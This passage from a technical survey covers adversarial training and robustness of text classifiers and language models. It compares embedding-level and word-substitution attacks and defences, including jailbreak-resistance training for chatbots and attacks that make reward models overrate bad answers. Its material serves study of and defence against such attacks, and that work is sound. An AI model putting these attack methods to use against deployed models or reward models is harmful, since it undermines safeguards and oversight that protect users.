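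In the invented film classifier, the margin for "good" is 1.0 and the weight vector (2, 1) has length √5. The worst change within an L2 budget of 0.3 lowers the margin by 0.3√5, to about 0.33. For any linear classifier, the worst margin is the original margin minus the budget ε times the length of the weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the L∞ version, in which the sum of the weights' absolute values replaces the length.

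The next table compares the film classifier with one that has half the weights and a different constant. Both give "good" a margin of 1.0.

| Margin | Length of weights | Loss on "good" | Worst margin, ε = 0.3 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e₁ + e₂ − 1.5 | 2.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| e₁ + 0.5e₂ − 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Ordinary training doesn't favor either classifier on this word, while adversarial training favors the smaller weights. It can't shrink them freely, because they also have to separate the classes. The second classifier gives "passable" a margin of only −0.1, compared with −1.2 for the first. If the training data included "passable film" as a negative review, a tiny change to its embedding would make the second classifier mislabel it.

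Weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, adds their size to the loss. According to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), in linear models adversarial training shifts the data relative to the loss, while weight decay scales the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty in adversarial training fades once the classifier is confident. With the original weights and a budget of 0.3, the attack adds 0.23 to the loss at a margin of 1 but less than 0.01 at a margin of 5, while weight decay adds the same amount at both margins. On handwritten digits, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5 per cent error on its training data.

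Adversarial training discourages a boundary close to the data. It can still produce a very overconfident classifier, because multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the worst margin from 0.33 to 3.3 and lowers the worst loss without moving the boundary.

### What one-step training did for images

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mixture of clean images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Its error rate on such altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86 to 90 per cent.

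Kurakin and colleagues tried the same idea on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions made by a single step towards the least likely class. They drew a new ε for each image, because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly after ordinary and adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary, ε = 2 | Adversarial, ε = 2 | Ordinary, ε = 16 | Adversarial, ε = 16 |
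|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 30.8 | 73.5 | 29.5 | 73.9 |
| Many steps, least likely class | 23.3 | 29.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 31.4 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 23.2 |

The training protected almost completely against the one-step attack it used, but hardly at all against iterative attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Someone who tested only one-step attacks would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples, without any benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later made iterative training work on smaller images, and found that the networks needed more capacity than ordinary classification requires. Their best digit classifier kept more than 89 per cent accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their best CIFAR-10 classifier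 kept 46 per cent.

One-step training can also cause what Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. When they trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method, it was *more* accurate on the adversarial images than on the clean ones. The method uses the true label to choose the perturbation, and its single step is so predictable that a network can learn to recognise it. In the film classifier, a sign step always lowers both entries of a positive word and raises both entries of a negative one. A more complex model that detected this shift could infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

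The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack, or one that did not use the true label. They recommend replacing the true label with the model's own prediction when testing a classifier. They also found a small leak in the digit classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues, at most 79 labels out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed it because the other errors far outnumbered the leaks.

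### A gain in ordinary accuracy

Miyato and colleagues brought one-step adversarial training to text in 2016. They trained an LSTM and perturbed its embeddings with the single L2 step described earlier. The training loss was the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed embeddings.

Their rescaling of the embeddings keeps the model from lowering the adversarial loss just by enlarging them. In the film example, doubling every embedding and halving the weights would raise the worst margin for "good" from 0.33 to 0.66 without making the model any better at classifying reviews. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of image networks, the networks similarly made the activations in those layers very large.

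On IMDB reviews, Miyato and colleagues used ε = 5 as a standard for comparing their models. A rescaled word embedding with 256 entries has a length of about 16, so a perturbation of this size could move one word's embedding by about a third of its length. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, it moves each embedding by about 2 per cent of its length.

They also tested virtual adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities. It needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled reviews, and its perturbations can't leak the true label. The table gives percentage error rates on unaltered test texts. Elec contains electronics reviews, RCV1 contains news stories on 55 topics, and Rotten Tomatoes contains short extracts from film reviews.

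| | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.39 | 6.21 | **5.91** |
| Elec | 6.24 | 5.61 | **5.54** |
| RCV1 | 7.40 | 7.12 | **7.05** |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.9 | **16.8** | 19.1 |
| DBpedia | 0.90 | 0.79 | **0.76** |

On the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, virtual adversarial training made about 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline. Random perturbations lowered the error rate only to 7.20 per cent, or to 6.78 per cent with the unlabelled reviews, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. Virtual adversarial training did badly on Rotten Tomatoes, which has few labelled sentences and millions of unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspect that training on this dataset favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

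All of these gains are in clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues did not attack their classifiers with altered text, and their only evidence about word changes was indirect and came from the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. This made a small change to an embedding less likely to reverse a word's meaning, but attacks that substitute synonyms don't depend on reversing meaning.

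Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training raised accuracy here because a model with little labelled data tends to memorise it, and adversarial perturbations make this harder. They suggest it lowered accuracy on ImageNet because models there still make many errors on their own training data, so memorisation is not a problem and the perturbations only make the task harder.

### FreeLB: using every gradient twice

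In projected gradient training, the backward passes during the attack only move the perturbation. But a backward pass can also give the gradient with respect to the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, averages these weight gradients over the K attack steps and updates the weights once at the end. It takes K passes instead of K + 1 and trains on K perturbed versions of the text instead of one.

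FreeLB trains on milder perturbations than projected gradient training would. Suppose both methods take three steps of 0.1 on "good film", starting from no perturbation. Projected gradient training would use only the end point, where the margin is 0.33. FreeLB would use the points before each step, where the margins are 1.0, 0.78 and 0.55, and would never train on the end point. With the two steps that Zhu and colleagues preferred for SST-2, the classifier trains on one random perturbation and one that has followed the gradient for a single step.

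Many language models use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each pass to prevent memorising. With dropout, the attack would run against a slightly different network at every step, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off throughout the K steps. On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.1 to 88.1 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent after ordinary training.

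FreeLB, like the work of Miyato and colleagues, focused mainly on clean accuracy. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Scores rose by 3.7 points on RTE and 0.1 on SST-2, but fell slightly on MRPC, a paraphrase detection task. The larger gains on some small datasets fit the idea that the training prevents memorising, though MRPC is also small.

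They also measured how much an attack on the embeddings could raise the loss. On CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the median increase was 0.0006 after ordinary training, 0.0001 after FreeLB and 0.013 after projected gradient training. Projected gradient training, the standard method, therefore made the model about 20 times more sensitive than ordinary training did. None of these tests involved replacing a word.

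### Does it stop word substitutions?

Li and colleagues ran that test in their 2021 comparison of defences. They let the attacks change at most 30 per cent of the words in AG News stories and 10 per cent in IMDB reviews, with up to 50 candidate replacements for each word. The altered text also had to stay similar to the original by an automatic measure.

FreeLB++ is a version of FreeLB that drops the L2 limit on the perturbation and takes more steps, apparently 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Without projection, the perturbation can be as long as the number of steps times the step size α, so the number of steps limits its length instead. The table shows the percentage of texts that BERT classifiers labelled correctly.

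| | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AG News** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Projected gradient | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| **IMDB** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Projected gradient | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
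| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Training on altered embeddings therefore gave some protection against altered words and also slightly raised clean accuracy. FreeLB++ did much better than FreeLB in five of the six comparisons, but scored two points lower against BERT-Attack on AG News. Each figure under attack comes from 1,000 texts, so that difference could be chance, but the longer search showed no benefit there.

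When Li and colleagues relaxed the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 in projected gradient training, accuracy under TextFooler doubled from 21.8 to 43.6 per cent. Removing the limit gave 45.2 per cent. They attribute this to exploration: a few short steps cover only a small region around each text, and a strong attack leaves that region. Too many steps, however, produce points that no longer resemble the text, and training on them damages the model. In their tests, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, and FreeLB++ was most robust at 30.

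The distances between words support this explanation. In the film example, the nearest word to "good" is "fine", at a distance of 0.640. A classifier could resist every change within a budget of 0.3 and still mislabel the review after any substitution, because no other word lies within that budget. Testing the classifier at the distances where real words are requires a longer perturbation.

The gain does not always carry over to other datasets. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) reports results for FreeLB++ on Yelp reviews under the same restrictions. Compared with ordinary training, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.5 to 8.8 per cent but lowered its accuracy under BERT-Attack. With RoBERTa, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 14.9 to 46.0 per cent.

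### The objection that no text looks like this

Even with perturbations of the right length, the classifier trains on inputs that nobody can type and may never see the substitutions that an attacker would choose. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* cites this mismatch as an explanation for the limited success of embedding-level training. In its tests of the language model DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy under TextFooler was only slightly higher after FreeLB (19.5 per cent) and projected gradient training (19.9) than after ordinary training (17.8).

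A variant of projected gradient training that also normalised gradients while updating the model had far higher accuracy under TextFooler, at 58.0 per cent, but it also made the classifier almost 100 per cent confident in nearly every prediction. TextFooler chooses words by how much they change the probabilities, which hardly moved here. An attacker can avoid this problem by dividing the logits by a temperature, chosen so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled texts. Adversarial examples made against the rescaled model work equally well on the original. With this change to the attack, accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent, no better than after ordinary training.

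The same paper produced the illusion without any adversarial training. Scaling up the logits of an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8 to 54.4 per cent, although the predicted label of every text stayed the same. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with SAFER, a defence that classifies many copies of a text with random synonyms swapped in. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8 per cent when SAFER averaged the logits of the copies and 78.6 per cent when it took a vote, because a vote hides the small changes in score that guide the attack. Li and colleagues recommend averaging for fair tests.

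The comparison by Li and colleagues predates the test with rescaled logits. Running that test on FreeLB++ would show how much of its lead is real.

Using a high temperature *during training*, which pushes the logits further apart as in defensive distillation, gave a more durable gain. With a temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8 to 26.8 per cent for a model without adversarial training, and from 19.5 to 25.2 per cent for FreeLB. These figures account for rescaled logits, which would have exposed a gain due only to overconfidence. Clean accuracy fell by about one point or less.

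### Which layer to perturb

Altinisik and colleagues offer a geometric reason why embedding-level training helps BERT's clean accuracy more than its robustness. The vectors a layer produces for real texts fill only part of the available space. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point within that part, just as two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a sheet of paper in a room. They estimated this dimension from each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

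In the early layers of BERT and RoBERTa, the intrinsic dimension is high relative to the size of the layer, so a perturbed embedding is likely to stay near the region of real texts. There it acts much like an extra training example and improves clean accuracy. In image networks and generative language models, the relative dimension is lowest near the input, so perturbations there tend to leave the region of real data. Learning to handle such points improves robustness. This explanation goes further than the one about memorising because it predicts that the choice of layer matters.

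BERT's relative dimension falls towards the last layer, so Altinisik and colleagues moved the attack there. Their method, SMAAT, perturbs the final embedding of the special token at the front of the text and retrains only the classifying layer. This shortens the backward passes, so training runs about three times as fast as standard adversarial training. The table gives BERT's average accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a third synonym attack.

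| | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 47.1 | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| SMAAT | 73.5 | 67.4 | 75.9 |

Clean accuracy did not fall on any of the three. The gains are remarkable for a method that changes only the last layer. Everything beneath that layer is fixed, so substituting a word changes the layer's input as much as before, and only a better-placed decision boundary could make the classifier more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had advised against perturbing the final hidden layer, because the simple layer after it has little capacity to learn to resist perturbations.

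Overconfidence might account for part of the result. AdvGLUE's adversarial texts were prepared in advance, so the tested model's scores cannot interfere with the attack. On this benchmark, SMAAT raised BERT's average accuracy from 39.5 to 45.1 per cent, and FreeLB++ raised it to 42.5. The tasks differ, so this does not prove that the larger gains do not reflect real robustness, but attacking SMAAT with rescaled logits would be a simple check.

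*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also links robustness to dimension, this time in image classifiers. It examines the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, although none had been trained to reduce it. Even for the most robust, the dimension was about 150 by the nearest-neighbour estimate, compared with about 24 for natural images. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns a different quantity from the one Altinisik and colleagues measured.

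### Generative language models

Developers can use the same training to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests even when an attacker adds text meant to bypass its safeguards. Searching for such text at every training step takes a lot of computation, so Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings of the request instead, which they describe as orders of magnitude more efficient. One part of their loss teaches the model to resist these perturbations, and another keeps it useful on ordinary requests. They found that the resistance can extend to attacks made of real tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that other versions perturb the model's intermediate layers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context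 Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model to explain why training on embeddings helps against real tokens. The mismatch between perturbed embeddings and real text still matters in practice. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which improves on embedding-only training by mixing in some real-token attacks, at a similar running time.

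## Adversarial training with altered words

When the training examples must be real text, the inner attack can no longer follow the gradient to a point of high loss and has to search among rewrites of the original. Yoo and Qi (2021) calculate in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text of N words with M possible replacements for each has (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions. A text of twenty words with ten replacements each has about 670 billion billion. Attacks try only a tiny share of these, but a thorough search can still take tens of thousands of passes through the classifier for one example.

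Replacing words can also change a text's correct label, a risk that small moves in the embedding space mostly avoid. Training assumes that the altered text keeps its original label. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment, so the classifier should change its answer. An attack that looks for the highest loss is more likely to choose such a replacement. In the invented film classifier, the loss for the label "positive" is 0.51 on "fine film" and 1.46 on "passable film". The attack therefore picks "passable", and the next update trains the classifier to treat "passable film" as praise.

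### Stored examples and fresh ones

The approach that takes the least compute is to run the attack once against a finished classifier, add the results to the training data and train again. But the new classifier may make mistakes that those examples don't cover. Suppose the film classifier trains on "good film" and a stored copy of "passable film", both labelled positive, and learns the margin 1.5 − 2e₂. It gives "passable" a margin of 1.3 and "good" a margin of 0.5, but "fine", which the old classifier got right, gets −0.3. Attacking the new classifier in the next round would find "fine", which the stored example can't reveal.

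Hou and colleagues tested a BERT classifier whose training data included stored adversarial versions of the SST-2 sentences. The TextFooler attack succeeded on 81.2 per cent of sentences, only slightly less than the 82.8 per cent against a classifier with ordinary training. The stored examples did not come from TextFooler, so the test also measures how well such examples prepare a classifier for an unfamiliar attack.

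Using fresh examples takes more computation because the attack has to run throughout training. Most work on word-level adversarial training has therefore focused on reducing the computation the attack needs.

### Training on misprints

HotFlip scores every possible swap with a single gradient, which made it practical to generate new adversarial examples while training a character-level classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified the method further for training by computing one gradient for each news story and changing the highest-scoring 20 per cent of its characters all at once. At test time they used the full beam search. The table compares this training method with random character changes and with the embedding perturbations of Miyato and colleagues, adapted to characters.

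| Training | Error on unaltered stories | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | **7.65%** | **69.32%** |

Training on real misprints protected the classifier better than training on perturbed embeddings. On clean text, it also raised the number of stories labelled correctly by about 47 out of 7,600. If the success rates count only stories that the classifier first labelled correctly, robust accuracy rose from about 2 to 28 per cent. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider the remaining error unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the beam search, which is stronger than the attack used in training. They didn't repeat the experiment with words, for which their strict attack had found hardly enough adversarial examples to train on.

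### Making synonym attacks fast enough

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, apply HotFlip's estimate g · (b − a) to synonyms. For each word, the method (FGPM) lists the words within a distance of 0.5 in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. It makes the swap with the highest score, recalculates the gradient and repeats, changing at most a quarter of the words. The linear estimate is probably more reliable here than in HotFlip's word-level tests, because the candidates are close synonyms.

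Against an LSTM on AG News, FGPM took 29 seconds to attack 200 texts. The next fastest attack took 643 seconds, and a genetic attack, the strongest in most of the tests, took 13 hours. FGPM is therefore fast enough to attack the current weights throughout training. The training loss gives equal weight to the original and altered texts, and adds a penalty for any difference between their logits. In the table, clean accuracy is measured on the whole test set, and accuracy under the genetic attack is measured on 200 texts.

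| Classifier | Clean, ordinary | Clean, FGPM training | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, FGPM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, convolutional | 92.3 | 91.8 | 30.0 | 88.0 |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.6 | 92.0 | 26.5 | 88.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 72.3 | 71.0 | 3.5 | 62.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 75.1 | 74.2 | 5.5 | 67.5 |

These gains are very large, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point. The logit penalty accounts for some of the improvement. Without it, the convolutional AG News classifier kept 75.0 per cent accuracy under the genetic attack instead of 88.0. Five attacks of quite different strengths all left the classifier trained with the penalty at exactly 88.0 per cent. It may be that few of the permitted synonyms can still fool it, or that the penalty flattens the scores that guide the searches. Adversarial texts made against other models were no better at fooling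 it, which is some evidence for the first explanation. But all the attacks swapped synonyms, as the training did, so the results are little guide to how the classifier would handle other kinds of change.

Yoo and Qi's A2T attack makes adversarial training practical for BERT. TextFooler ranks words for attack by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the classifier. A2T ranks them by gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. Both attacks use a neural network to check whether the new text is similar to the original, but A2T's is smaller and needs a tenth of the memory. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

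Yoo and Qi make new examples before each pass through the training data, not before each update. The new examples equal 20 per cent of the data, or 4,000 for their 20,000 IMDB training reviews. At the measured speed, making 4,000 examples would take at least 6.7 hours on similar hardware, or 19 hours with TextFooler. Of the shares they tried, including larger ones, 20 per cent gave the most robust model.

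The next table shows BERT's accuracy before and after A2T training. Accuracy under attack is calculated from clean accuracy and the attacks' success rates, assuming that the attacks started from texts BERT had classified correctly.

| | No attack | Under A2T | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0 → 94.5 | 53.7 → 82.5 | 14.1 → 32.1 |
| MR | 85.4 → 85.6 | 67.6 → 74.3 | 7.2 → 8.0 |
| Yelp | 96.3 → 96.7 | 71.9 → 85.6 | 42.5 → 40.7 |
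| SNLI | 90.3 → 90.2 | 42.2 → 76.1 | 2.3 → 7.0 |

The training works well against A2T itself, but it helps noticeably against TextFooler only on IMDB. Yoo and Qi's two versions of the training lowered the success rates of four published attacks in all but five of 64 comparisons, a result they emphasise, but many of the reductions are only one or two percentage points.

Stored examples can mislead in testing as well as in training. In Yoo and Qi's tests, the A2T-trained classifier correctly labelled 94.0 per cent of the altered IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary classifier. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained classifier directly, it succeeded on 66.0 per cent of reviews.

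### TextGrad training on SST-2

Hou and colleagues used TextGrad, their attack based on projected gradients, to train BERT on SST-2. The attack took 5 steps with one restart in training, and 20 steps with up to 10 restarts in testing. They compared it with other methods, including InfoBERT, ASCC and TRADES. InfoBERT combines perturbed embeddings with terms from information theory. ASCC perturbs each embedding only within the region spanned by the word and its synonyms. TRADES, a training loss from work on images, balances clean accuracy against robustness. Every figure is the percentage of sentences labelled correctly, and the average leaves out clean accuracy.

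| Training | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-R | AdvGLUE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 15.5 |
| *On embeddings* | | | | | | | |
| Projected gradient | 92.3 | 10.2 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 36.8 | 19.7 |
| FreeLB | **93.5** | 7.3 | 26.2 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| InfoBERT | 92.9 | 6.5 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 12.8 | 28.5 | 15.1 |
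| ASCC | 87.9 | 7.0 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 18.2 |
| *On words* | | | | | | | |
| TextFooler | 88.2 | 16.0 | **49.7** | 20.8 | 19.8 | **54.9** | 32.2 |
| TextGrad | 80.4 | 50.6 | 33.9 | 27.6 | **41.1** | 53.5 | 41.3 |
| TextGrad with TRADES | 81.5 | **55.9** | 35.5 | **32.0** | 39.4 | 51.4 | **42.9** |

Each kind of word-level training helps most against the attack used in that training. Protection against other attacks seems to depend partly on the source of their substitute words. TextGrad, BERT-Attack and BAE-R all use suggestions from a masked language model, while TextFooler uses neighbours in an embedding space. TextGrad training raises accuracy under BAE-R from 12.5 to 41.1 per cent, while TextFooler training raises it only to 19.8. Neither kind of training included BAE-R, but its substitutions are probably more like those used in TextGrad training. Similarly, TextFooler training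 comes out slightly ahead on the fixed AdvGLUE texts, which were produced partly with TextFooler.

TRADES improves TextGrad's own robust accuracy by five points. Wang and colleagues found that TRADES removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training with FGPM, and they concluded that such losses don't suit text. The TextGrad result shows that this conclusion was too general.

TextGrad training nearly triples the error rate on ordinary sentences, from 6.9 to 19.6 per cent. If all errors are equally serious, the training is worthwhile only when TextGrad has altered more than 22 per cent of incoming sentences, because below that share it increases the total number of errors. For TextFooler, the threshold is 41 per cent.

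Hou and colleagues also measured attack success rates against six robustly trained BERT models. Two of these were trained on stored adversarial examples, and one of those two was also trained on blends of the internal representations of different texts. RTE is the small set of sentence pairs on which FreeLB had improved clean accuracy. The first column of numbers is calculated from accuracies before and after the attack where these are available.

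| Training | TextGrad, SST-2 | TextFooler, SST-2 | TextGrad, RTE | TextFooler, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 82.8 | 71.9 | 59.6 |
| Stored examples | 89 or more | 81.2 | 80.1 | 62.4 |
| Stored examples and blends | 89 or more | 81.6 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
| Projected gradient | 89.0 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 56.2 |
| FreeLB | 92.2 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 63.4 |
| InfoBERT | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 68.4 |
| ASCC | 92.0 | 83.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |

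None of the six defences offers much protection against TextGrad on SST-2. On RTE, four of them make the model easier for TextGrad to fool than ordinary training does.

### When the training label is wrong

Human judgements may explain why training with TextGrad lowers clean accuracy so much. Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE-R had altered successfully, and asked four people to label the altered versions. On average, they gave the original label to 43.5 per cent of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75 per cent of BAE-R's. With two classes, random guessing would match the original label 50 per cent of the time. If the sentences made during training were similar, more than half of the successful ones trained the classifier on a label that a reader would reject.

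This also makes the robust accuracy of 50.6 per cent harder to interpret. A classifier that agreed with the human judges would count as fooled on most of these sentences. A classifier could score better by learning to ignore words that change the sentiment, but it would then also misclassify ordinary reviews.

Results from the other methods fit this explanation. Misprints and close synonyms rarely change a label, and training on them either raised clean accuracy or lowered it by about a point at most. Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that takes its words from a masked language model. It lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, for example from 90.3 to 87.9 per cent on SNLI. Training on TextFooler's rewrites, which often change the meaning, lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by five points. But TextGrad is also a stronger attack than the others, which may itself make training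 harder. Training with TextGrad's search limited to close synonyms would help separate the two causes.

### The case for perturbed embeddings

Hou and colleagues conclude that embedding-level training cannot defend against strong attacks like their TextGrad. Their SST-2 results support this, since none of the four embedding methods keeps more than 10.2 per cent accuracy under TextGrad. However, their FreeLB took only two steps of 0.1, and their projected gradient training took five steps of 0.03. Li and colleagues got most of their best results from FreeLB++, which takes many more steps, but Hou and colleagues did not test it against TextGrad. FreeLB++ would probably lose some of its lead, because TextGrad is the stronger attack, but a fair comparison should include it.

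Embedding-level training also takes less compute. If TextGrad drew its usual 20 samples per step, five steps would take 100 forward and backward passes per sentence, compared with five for projected gradient training. Hou and colleagues found that robust accuracy levelled off after two epochs, so a short training run may be enough.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, report more favourable results for embeddings. They studied models that score texts instead of sorting them into classes, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. An attack edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one. Attacks took one step in training and up to 512 in testing. The table gives success rates against reward models, with the average number of edits in brackets, counting a failed attack as 512. The attack in the fourth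 column of figures inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The last column gives the percentage of unaltered pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 | 63.3 |
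| HotFlip | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | **0.03** | **63.4** |
| Several methods combined | **62.7** (276) | **64.7** (272) | **97.0** (83) | **0.03** | 62.9 |

Training on perturbed embeddings forces the attacker to make more edits, and HotFlip training forces even more. Training on word swaps gives little protection against inserted sentences, and combining methods gives the best overall protection. No method lowers accuracy by more than half a point here. One reason may be that the training rule penalises the model only when an altered text scores higher than the original. This rule still makes sense if the edits ruin the text, whereas a classifier's training label may then be wrong.

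In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) trained five language models for Bangla sentiment classification on stored adversarial texts. BAE succeeded on 56.2 per cent of texts after training on paraphrases, 54.8 per cent after training on texts translated into English and back, and 51.7 per cent after training on every kind of attack. This combined training also gave the lowest success rate, or tied for it, against each of the other four attacks. The gaps are small, and each configuration ran only once. The total benefit of the training is unknown because there are no matching results for undefended models. The choice of language model mattered more, with BAE's average success rate ranging from 40.2 per cent on MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, to 64.2 per cent on BanglishBERT.

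*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) agrees with Hou and colleagues about the limits of numerical perturbations, calling them "only very crude proxies" for real rewording. It trains its detector on paraphrases written by a large language model. Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrases gave little protection against token swaps, but they may suit a detector whose attackers reword whole messages.

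### Larger classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models. Their main attack, GCG, derives from HotFlip. It adds ten tokens to the end of a text, uses the gradient to find promising replacements for those tokens, and tests the replacements on the classifier. The original words stay in place, so the correct label rarely changes.

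Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Each round of their adversarial training attacks 200 texts using the current weights, adds the altered texts to a pool, and trains on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds, which produced only 1,000 attacked texts in total, the attack's success rates on several tasks had fallen from above 90 per cent to below 20. More rounds brought them below 5 per cent for models of every size, and clean accuracy usually held steady or improved. This again suggests that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy much when the altered texts keep their labels.

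Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round required more. They were also more robust to some unfamiliar attacks. After training on tokens added at the end of a spam message, the larger models resisted tokens inserted 90 per cent of the way through, but no model resisted tokens inserted at the beginning, even though the method for choosing them was the same.

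Howe and colleagues then compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed for a 2 per cent success rate. For example, if the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, the defender would have to use 100 times as much to make the attacker use 10 times as much. Larger models took more computation to attack, though, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of much larger models might eventually have the advantage. That suggestion extrapolates from one family of attacks, none of which swaps the words already in the text.

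### Bounding every permitted substitution

Adversarial training can only prepare a classifier for the rewrites that an attack finds. Certified training instead calculates a limit on the damage that any permitted combination of substitutions can do. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues applied one such method, interval bound propagation, to word substitution in 2019. For each word, the method finds the smallest and largest value of every embedding entry among the permitted replacements. It then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to get limits on the logits. If the lowest margin these limits allow is above zero, no permitted substitution can change the label. Training reduces the highest loss the limits allow.

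Suppose an attacker may replace "good" with "fine" in the film review. The first entry of the embedding then lies between 0.5 and 1.0, and the second between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst corner of this box is (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is zero, so the method cannot certify the review. But the review is safe, because the margin is 1.0 for "good" and 0.4 for "fine", and neither word's embedding is at the worst corner. In a deep network, this looseness in the bounds can grow from layer to layer, and training has to compensate by making the classifier less sensitive.

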